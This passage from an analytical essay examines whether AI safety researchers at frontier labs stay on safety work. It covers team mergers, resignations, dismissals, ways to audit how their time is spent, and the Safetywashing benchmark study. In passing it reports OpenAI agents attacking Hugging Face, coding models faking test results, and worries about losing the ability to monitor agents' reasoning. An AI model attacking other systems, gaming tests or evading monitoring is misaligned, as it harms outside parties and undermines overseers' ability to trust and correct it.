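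This is a sensible reason to merge the teams, but a safety-only researcher has reason to find the memo worrying as well as flattering. More frequent releases mean more launch work for existing staff unless the company hires enough people to absorb it. Glaese had also been responsible for Codex, a commercial product, while leading the alignment team. An executive with that background knows how to get a safety method into a product, but also has practice weighing safety work against commercial deadlines.

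Turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders matters to anyone relying on an informal understanding. Achiam resigned in the same week as Heidecke, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. A researcher who had agreed with one of them to stay off capability work would have had to explain the agreement to somebody new. Heidecke's departure doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted weaker safety checks, and Gizmodo, which listed the company's many departed safety leaders, noted that there was no direct evidence that it was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

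#### Mądry's move from Preparedness to reasoning

The best-documented transfer from a safety post to capability work is that of Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor who set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 and led it. The Information reported that in July 2024 OpenAI told employees he would take a "bigger role within the research organization" and focus on fundamental work in reasoning. A person who saw the announcement thought the new role looked much less prominent than the old one.

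Research on reasoning is capability work under the performance test, and OpenAI released o1 two months later. Mądry's case therefore shows that OpenAI would move the head of a safety team to capability work. It doesn't show that OpenAI broke an accommodation, because there is no public sign that Mądry had asked to work only on safety or objected to the move.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who took over Preparedness with Lilian Weng, later left the post too. In 2025 he became what he called an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare, because he missed hands-on work. He seems to have chosen this move to product work, but outsiders who saw only a list of who moved where couldn't tell it from a forced one.

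### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate parts of its work, such as biological and cyber risks. The report attracted attention partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original article and said it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but pointed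 out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed that the work had been divided by subject.

The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. Both say that several people each lead the work on one kind of risk, and that Scandinaro no longer leads all of it. They disagree over whether those people and their staff still form one team, and public evidence doesn't settle the question. OpenAI's statement that they all report to the head of safety gives some support to its version, while the newspaper's sources and the apparent lack of a new head of Preparedness support the newspaper's.

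For someone who tests models for biological risks, the team's name matters less than who assigns the work. If OpenAI's account is right, the evaluator still works for a safety leader and may barely notice the change. If the work has moved into teams that also train or sell models, the evaluator's new manager also has non-safety work to assign.

TNW reported that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, moved after about five months to study the implications of AI that improves itself. Unlike Mądry, he continued to work on a safety topic. But Preparedness had lost its third known head in less than three years, and a promise that depends on a team's head is unreliable if the head changes that often.

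### The arguments for and against integration

Supporters of merging safety teams with research say that a separate team gets the information it needs too late. If safety staff first see a model when training is nearly over, they can filter its outputs or ask for a delay, but they can't easily change the data or rewards that caused a problem. Staff who work beside the training team can raise the problem when it is easier to fix. Rohin Shah's description of how hard it is to fit a safety method into Gemini supports this argument.

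Separation can also strain relations between colleagues. After Superalignment closed, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the team apart from other research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". According to TNW's article on Preparedness, warnings can also pile up in a central risk team without anyone acting on them, because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the models.

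Critics' main objection to a merger, summarised in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, is that safety staff who report inside research have less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than staff with their own reporting line. A head of safety with a separate line can take a disagreement with the head of research to the chief executive. If the same person leads both teams, they may settle the disagreement before the chief executive hears about it.

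OpenAI's history only partly supports that objection. Superalignment was a separate team, yet it couldn't get its computing power. One of its leaders was also the company's chief scientist, so even then safety and research were not fully separate at the top. Less than three months after the merger under Glaese, the merged organisation stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, though under unusual outside pressure.

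#### Why a merger makes reassignment easier

Even if integration improves the company's models, it can make a safety-only role harder to keep. Suppose a training run is late and needs an engineer who knows reinforcement learning. If safety has its own executive and budget, that executive has a reason to object to losing an engineer to another group. An executive who runs both groups can move the engineer without asking anybody or losing staff, and might sincerely believe that the move is good for safety because the engineer will notice problems during training.

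This argument is based on incentives, and public accounts of OpenAI's merger don't name any researcher whom Glaese moved to capability work against their will. Informal promises are easiest to forget during a messy reorganisation, and Axios cited a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of one in August.

A company could get most of the benefit of integration without this drawback. Safety researchers can sit with the training team, attend its meetings and use its tools while someone outside research still approves any change to their duties. The decision to launch can also stay with people who are not responsible for finishing the model. Keeping these two decisions separate slows the company down a little, which is presumably why companies are tempted to merge them too.

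### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind has kept ASAT as a named team under Shah while moving more of its work towards Gemini, so a member's job can gradually shift towards production without any change to the organisation chart.

Google's reporting line also resembles OpenAI's new one. Shah's manager, Anca Dragan, also co-leads post-training for Gemini. Critics who worry that Glaese's position weakens the independence of safety work at OpenAI have the same reason to worry about Dragan's at Google. The main difference is stability. Shah has published his team's priorities and working habits over several years, so people can see what has changed.

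Anthropic spreads its safety research across several teams. Its stress-testing team provides a second opinion but doesn't give safety a fully separate chain of command. Jared Kaplan was already Anthropic's chief science officer when the company appointed him Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, so he was partly responsible for the models he would have to judge.

No transfers like those at OpenAI appear to be documented at Anthropic or Google. Some moves at Anthropic have been into safety work, like that of the product engineers in August 2026, or within it, like Evan Hubinger's move from the stress-testing team to leading alignment science. This is mildly reassuring, but journalists have followed OpenAI's internal affairs much more closely, and a quiet transfer of three people at Google would probably go unreported.

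Meta provides a clearer example of the reassignment that safety-only researchers fear. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to the group that built its generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible development. The team had worked more on issues like bias than on catastrophic risk, but a member who had refused to do product work could still have been moved to a product group.

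### Departures from OpenAI

People who can't restore the old arrangement can resign. Resigning reliably ends their contribution to work they object to, and some former employees have used it to draw attention to their reasons. Public statements by people who left are more often about the company's direction than about their own assignments.

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 because he disagreed with its leaders about priorities. He said the disagreement had gone on for some time, and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He did not say that anyone had asked him to do capability work. A shortage of computing power may have pushed his team towards such work, but that is an inference.

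Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue the same kind of research, so leaving let him change the conditions of his work without giving it up. A researcher who objects to every frontier laboratory doesn't have that option.

#### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He told Goldman that he was already considering leaving before the board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and that the removal of three safety-minded board members afterwards "sort of sealed the deal". He also said that there was a chilling effect on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what they could publish. None of these complaints was about being told to make models more capable.

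At the time, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign exit documents promising not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the requirement in May 2024 after it became public.

That August, Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Most of the others had left within a few months of each other. He didn't think the departures were coordinated, and described people as "individually giving up".

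The figure is an estimate by one former employee, Kokotajlo, and it depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. OpenAI also employed people who worked on the safety of its existing models, and the estimate doesn't show how many new researchers the company hired. Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it, but he could not speak for all of them.

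John Schulman, one of the best-known people on Goldman's list, gave a different reason for leaving. He had taken charge of alignment research at OpenAI after Leike left, and moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he left. He may have been polite, but his own account doesn't support counting him among the people who gave up on the company.

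#### Brundage and Robinson

A safety resignation is not always an accusation against the laboratory. Brundage thought he could be more effective outside OpenAI, and he had also found it difficult to publish what he wanted there. He believed that neither OpenAI nor any other laboratory was ready for AGI, but said he didn't think this was controversial among OpenAI's leaders.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, was more critical. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* summarises his essay for The Atlantic, in which he called the company's approach to development unsafe. He argued that before developers build systems far more capable than today's, they need new science to ensure that better models make safe decisions. He supported launches by writing safety reports, but his published reasons for leaving were about how the company develops AI, not a demand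 that he switch to capability research.

### Departures from Anthropic

#### Mrinank Sharma

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. In his public letter he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises as well as from AI. He said that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to spend time on poetry, among other things.

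Sharma may have meant the letter as an accusation that Anthropic had compromised on safety, and many readers took it that way, but he didn't name a decision, a project or a manager. The pressure he described could have come from launch deadlines, competition or the pace of the work. He did not say that Anthropic had asked him to do capability work. Some of his team's research counts as product work under the user test because it helped protect commercial models from misuse, but he presented that research as something he was proud of.

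#### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's case is often grouped with those of safety researchers, but he worked on capabilities. He spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then a few months on it at Anthropic before announcing his resignation on 8 September 2026, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The work he objected to was already his job, so Anthropic didn't need to reassign him to it.

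His stated reason was the race between companies. He wrote that neither employer was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected the pressure to race would eventually lead companies to cut corners.

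Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. As he pointed out, giving up that money makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's valuation. But he kept his OpenAI equity, which he called "blood money" at an event in November before promising to donate all its value to AI safety organisations. The sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but not evidence of how Anthropic treats safety-only staff, because he wasn't one of them.

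After leaving, he said that he would ideally do safety research, but that there wasn't enough time and only political action would slow the companies down. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios. Given his aims, leaving may well have achieved more than transferring to Anthropic's alignment team would have.

#### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Two safety team leads at Anthropic publicly supported much of what Coxon said but did not resign. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.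 He said commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building anyway.

Someone who strongly believes that AI is dangerous could therefore make either choice. Hubinger and Marks do safety work, so they can think the industry is reckless and still believe their own jobs reduce the danger. Coxon trained models and could not make that argument as easily.

Staff can also protest together without leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. People who sign a letter give up much less than people who resign, so a signature is weaker evidence of how strongly each person feels, but the companies keep staff who understand the models.

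### What a departure proves

Lawfare argued that if Leike, Kokotajlo and others who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 believed AI risk was deadly serious, they were giving up perhaps the best opportunity to work on the problem they considered most important. They would only do that, it argued, if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. The article also considered other explanations, such as that the employees didn't sincerely believe in the risk, or that the company had learned that its systems would never become dangerous enough to need Superalignment.

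A choice that requires sacrifice is evidence, as the argument assumes, but "the only reason" is too strong. Leike could continue his research at a competitor, and Brundage thought he would have more influence as an independent researcher. Someone may also leave because they are exhausted or want to publish freely, while still thinking their former team does useful work. A resignation shows that a person preferred some alternative to staying, but we need their explanation to know why.

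Showing that a company punished someone for refusing capability work requires evidence that a manager assigned the work, that the researcher declined it, and that the researcher suffered as a result. Leike, Kokotajlo, Sharma and Coxon did not publicly describe that sequence. Their departures can show serious disagreement with an employer, but not that refusals led to penalties.

The same accounts are equally poor evidence that refusing is safe. Researchers who decline a project without trouble have no reason to write about it, and neither do those who give in. Someone who leaves after a private dispute may keep quiet to protect friends or future job prospects. Public resignation letters come from a small and unusual group, so counting them can't show how often managers respect a refusal.

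#### The dismissals of October 2026

Dismissals are more direct evidence of what a company will punish. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in early October 2026, citing a "significant breach of trust". Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

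Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

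Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Leaking confidential information can be a legitimate reason to dismiss someone, but a company can also use it as a pretext. If Korbak's account is accurate, there was no written explanation, which makes the decision harder to defend.

OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Superalignment, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. Both disputes were about what the researchers could tell other people. Neither side said that any of the four had refused to do capability work.

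## How to test whether a safety-only arrangement holds

Because public departures are poor evidence, it is better to check a safety-only arrangement while the researcher still has the job. A useful check covers how the researcher spends their time, who uses what they make, who can move them to other work, and what happened the last time a colleague declined a task.

An employee can check most of this alone. A manager can check it for a whole team, and can better see how other teams use that team's work. An outsider can't see the records, but can ask the company for totals and the definitions behind them, and can ask former staff the same questions.

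### Recording how time is spent

The employee keeps a log, writing one line a week that notes the task, who asked for it and who is likely to use the result. Weekly entries help because someone who wants to believe they do only safety work will tend to remember the year that way. The log doesn't need technical details, so it shouldn't contain anything confidential.

Before the log begins, the employee and the manager should agree on what counts as safety work. Suppose, for example, that a researcher works 46 weeks in a year and spends 24 on safety research, 14 on launch support and 8 on a grader, a program that scores a model's answers. The grader is meant to catch coding models that fake their test results, but a few months later the post-training team starts using it as a reward in training. That makes it a dual-use result, so the researcher spent 17% of the year on dual-use work.

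| What counts as safety work | Sorting test | Weeks | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that only safety staff use | User | 24 | 52% |
| Research and launch support | Performance | 38 | 83% |
| Anything done to reduce harm | Purpose | 46 | 100% |

If the manager had promised that at least three quarters of the job would be safety work, the manager would have kept the promise under the performance test and broken it under the user test. The manager and the employee could honestly disagree about whether the promise was kept. A company that announces "83% safety work" tells outsiders very little unless it also says whether it counts launches as safety work.

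The result also depends on the date of the audit. Before the post-training team adopted the grader, all 8 weeks would have looked like ordinary safety research, and the share excluding launch support would have been 70% instead of 52%. How the researcher spent the time didn't change, so somebody has to reopen old records when another team adopts a tool.

Counting weeks can also hide long hours. If the researcher worked 60 hours a week during launches and 40 otherwise, research took up only 45% of the hours.

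### Tracing who uses each output

The next step is to list every dataset, grader, tool and paper the researcher produced, then check after six months and after a year who uses each one and whether it has gone into a training run. A software company already has much of this on file. The code repository shows which programs depend on a tool, and the settings for a training run list its data and graders. A manager can usually look these up. An employee without access can ask whoever runs post-training, while an outsider has to rely on published papers and system cards, which leave out a lot.

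The size of the researcher's contribution also depends on whether the other team had already planned a similar tool. If post-training staff were a month from finishing their own grader, the researcher saved them a month, but the contribution was larger if they hadn't thought of the idea.

A team's name is a bad guide to what its work is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as relevant to safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. They think some of this work would look like an ordinary capability paper if only the framing and the list of authors were changed.

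### The Safetywashing study

Tracing shows who uses an output, but not whether the team's goal differs from improving models in general. Ren and colleagues tried to measure this difference for safety benchmarks. They wanted to know which benchmarks make it easy to present capability improvements as safety progress, which they call safetywashing.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. That sum accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's value became its capabilities score. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56.

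Then they compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, the formula is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that two neighbours swap places, $\sum d^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. A correlation of zero means that knowing which model is more capable doesn't help predict which is safer.

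Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. The table gives some results for chat models, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising strong models) | 88.8% |
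| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past restrictions | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

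Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A team trying to raise its TruthfulQA score could therefore succeed by waiting for a larger model, but this wouldn't work for a team trying to reduce sycophancy, because the more capable models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to choose problems that will remain as models grow. This is good advice for someone in a safety-only role who wants to make improvements that larger models wouldn't bring anyway.

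#### What the correlations leave out

A comparison between different models can't show what a technique does. A researcher might find a way to make a model more truthful without making it cleverer, even though cleverer models are usually more truthful. The direct test is to train the same model with and without the technique and compare the two versions' safety and general scores. Ren and colleagues support such comparisons in principle but expect people to stop making them once a benchmark becomes popular. Even this test would have been misleading for InstructGPT, whose benchmark scores fell as it became more useful.

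Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would have one too. The result can depend heavily on the scoring rule, as it does with the R-Judge benchmark. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two standard ways. One measure had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy and the other 20.1%.

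The choice of models is another weakness. Eight of the 26 were different sizes of the same Qwen model, and all of them came out before companies began selling reasoning models. The audit that included R-Judge, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, covered up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and its results show that small samples can mislead. One way of scoring R-Judge had a correlation of 0.85 with a test of general knowledge on the first nine models, but only 0.16 on 20 models. The audit also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks on seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared on 18 models.

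The audit gives some encouraging evidence that safety is more than a by-product of capability. In a larger set of 41 models, those with similar knowledge scores had quite different safety scores depending on which company made them. That suggests developers' choices matter, although the auditors don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Problems with safety tests go well beyond these few. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, found significant shortcomings and recommended, among other things, working out what such tests can and can't measure.

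A manager can use a high correlation as a reason to question a team's target, but the correlation isn't a good enough measure to decide whether one person's project was capability work.

### Who can move the researcher to other work

An employee can test the arrangement by listing everyone who could change the employee's duties without consent, then marking those responsible for finishing a model or meeting a launch date. If every name is marked, nobody who could block a transfer has much reason to do so.

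Another test is to ask the manager and the manager's boss, separately, to describe the arrangement. If the boss has never heard of it, it probably won't last after the manager leaves.

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, is pessimistic about this check, arguing that senior people can always tell safety staff to do research they never signed up for, and that the staff must then comply or lose their jobs. That is close to the legal position in the United States, but Ellen does not consider how hard it might be for a manager to replace them.

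Ellen had also heard that Google managers were making DeepMind safety researchers spend some of their time preparing Gemini for launch. She said the story was third-hand and asked readers to check it. Weekly logs from a few members of the team would have quickly shown whether it was true, so a company has good reason to want its staff to keep such logs.

Outsiders can watch for changes in a team's job adverts. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, lists jobs at frontier laboratories on its job board. According to Ellen, it removed one of these listings after a complaint, because the job seemed more focused on capabilities than it had in the original posting. The change may have been innocent, but someone who had applied because of the first version would have wanted to know about it.

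### What happened the last time someone declined

Asking about the last time someone refused non-safety work is more useful than asking about the policy. A useful answer includes the task, the date and who asked for the work. The employee can then find out what the person did next, whether they kept their access to computing power and how their next performance review went. The penalty for refusing could be a dull assignment or a smaller bonus, so "they still work here" doesn't show that the person wasn't penalized. The person who refused is a better source than the manager who accepted the refusal.

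If nobody has been punished for refusing a task, that is weak evidence that the arrangement holds when there have been only a few refusals. Suppose three people on a team declined tasks and none was punished. If managers punished each refusal with probability $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^3$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 63%. By the usual 5% standard, three unpunished refusals therefore rule out only punishment rates above about 63%. Ten would rule out rates above about 26%, but few teams will have that many.

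If nobody has ever declined a task, the employee can turn down a small one early on that may not be safety work and see how the manager reacts. A manager who wants people to trust the arrangement can make this easier by offering such a task and saying that a refusal is fine. Neither test shows what would happen in the week before a launch, but a manager who is annoyed by a small refusal will probably also object to a larger one.

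The employee should also decide beforehand which findings would make them renegotiate or leave, as Joe Carlsmith did for some matters before he joined Anthropic. The 80,000 Hours career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company* emphasizes actually being willing to leave if the work turns out to be harmful. It lists the stress of repeatedly reassessing the job as a drawback.

### Whether a sound arrangement is enough

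An arrangement could pass all these checks without satisfying the strictest critics of frontier laboratories. Their main complaint is that most safety work at a laboratory enables or excuses further scaling, so they think a researcher does harm even if the company keeps every promise and never forces safety staff to do capability work.

Safety work enables scaling when it solves problems that would otherwise hold a company back. A company can't easily sell a chatbot that insults its customers, or let AI agents work on its own code unmonitored. Safety staff fix these problems, and the company moves on to a more capable model. Meanwhile, nobody has solved the harder problem of controlling systems much smarter than people. The critics add that companies give money and chips to safety projects that help their next release, so even researchers who choose their own topics drift towards such work.

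Safety work becomes an excuse for scaling when it makes a laboratory look more careful than it is. Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps laboratories recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to customers. If safety research raises people's confidence faster than it lowers the danger, they will accept more risk than they should. By this reasoning, an arrangement that works perfectly may be worse than one that obviously fails, because it gives people more confidence in the laboratory.

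Ellen also doubts that the research can succeed. Engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and Ellen thinks safety researchers will never catch up by inventing general methods to contain the models. Someone who agrees has little reason to care how small the research's contribution to scaling is, since they expect almost no benefit to weigh against it.

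Some people who did safety work at laboratories have come to share part of this view, including David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes is needed. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as it had recently done with GPT-6.1 Astra. Robinson's experience supports the claim that good reports don't make a company slow down enough, but it can't show whether those 12 launches would have been worse without him.

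Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He said the problem wasn't specific to one company. A better contract for safety staff wouldn't fix the problem he describes, which comes from competition between employers.

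### Replies to the critics

#### Access to frontier models

Access to the newest models is a good reason to join a laboratory for some projects, such as finding out how a training method changes a model's behaviour. It is a weaker reason for others. As *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out, government AI safety institutes, Apollo Research and METR test frontier models for dangerous capabilities from outside. A researcher should therefore ask whether their project needs inside access. If it only needs a fairly good model, they need another reason to join.

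#### Influence on practice

A reader replied to Ellen that people in an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs, so colleagues will take the danger of AI more seriously if some staff keep arguing persuasively that it could kill everyone. If everyone with that worry stays away, the company will be made up of people who don't share it. Ellen answered that a corporation is more than a group of people, since it hires and fires staff as it competes for profit, and those who most want power tend to reach the top.

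Both descriptions are partly true, and which one matters more probably depends on the decision. Staff opinion can change how a company trains or tests a model when the change takes little time or money, but it is much less likely to make a company drop out of a race. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra falls somewhere in between, since it delayed a product by weeks.

Insiders may also be able to warn the public if something goes badly wrong. The critics reply that companies will show the most alarming evidence only to a few senior people, that an employee can usually raise the alarm only once, and that outsiders may find the evidence less clear than the employee does. These are reasons not to take a junior job mainly to become a whistleblower, but they matter less to someone who is already senior.

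#### The person who would have taken the job

The same reader argued that if a safety-minded researcher turns down a job, someone less skilled and less worried about AI will take it, and the company will still use its safety team for publicity, only slightly less effectively. Ellen replied that this treats the choice as purely individual. If organisations like 80,000 Hours stopped recommending laboratory jobs, they would signal to a whole community that something was wrong, which one person quietly declining a job can't do.

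Ellen has a point about organisations that advise thousands of people, but it doesn't help much with one person's decision, especially if they can decline only in private. The replacement argument has the same flaw as Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF, because somebody else might have done the good part of the job too.

Another defence is that a responsible laboratory should win the race, so helping it is good even when the help speeds it up. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* includes this argument but notes that staff at competing laboratories can't all be right that theirs should win.

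80,000 Hours disagreed with Ellen and told him that laboratory jobs, even some outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers. Its career review is more cautious about individual jobs, saying that such a role may be the most useful option for some people but that some might be extremely harmful.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Let $B$ be the safety benefit of a piece of work, and let $C$ be the harm from all the faster AI progress connected with it. Some of that progress would have happened anyway, so let $f$ be the share that is due to the researcher. The work is worth doing if:

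$$B - fC > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad f < \frac{B}{C}$$

Suppose the benefit of the work is 3 and the harm from acceleration is 10, using invented numbers in the same units. Then the work is worth doing only if the researcher causes less than 30% of the acceleration.

A grader might provide 3 units of safety benefit but also speed up a company's training for 12 months, causing 10 units of harm. If another team would have built the same thing 3 months later, the researcher is responsible for 3 of those 12 months, or 25% of the harm. That is 2.5 units, so the net result is a gain of 0.5. If nobody else would have built it for 6 months, the researcher's share is 50%, or 5 units, and the net result is a loss of 2.

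The gain is 0.5 only if nobody else would have produced any of the safety benefit. If a replacement would have achieved half of it, the researcher adds only 1.5, the break-even share falls to 15%, and the same grader does more harm than good. People who use the replacement argument often apply it only to $C$.

The calculation also leaves out the harm from making the company look safe. If that harm is $E$, the condition becomes $B - fC - E > 0$. If $E$ is 1, the break-even share falls from 30% to 20%. If $E$ is 3 or more, the work isn't worth doing even when the researcher causes no acceleration at all. This is the critics' argument in its simplest form, and showing that a researcher never works on capabilities doesn't answer it.

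#### Quantities nobody has measured

There are no reliable estimates for any of these numbers. Nobody has measured how much one researcher, or even one safety team, reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody knows how much harm comes from powerful AI arriving a month sooner, and people who have thought hard about it disagree by large factors. The harm from making a company look safe may be the hardest to measure, because it depends on what politicians, recruits and customers would have done if the safety team hadn't existed.

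The share of acceleration due to a researcher is also usually a guess. Even for RLHF, whose history is unusually well documented, informed estimates of how much sooner the work brought powerful AI range from a few days to a couple of months. But this is the one quantity an audit can help estimate, because a dated note that the post-training team already had a half-finished grader, or had never thought of one, is better evidence than anyone's memory five years later.
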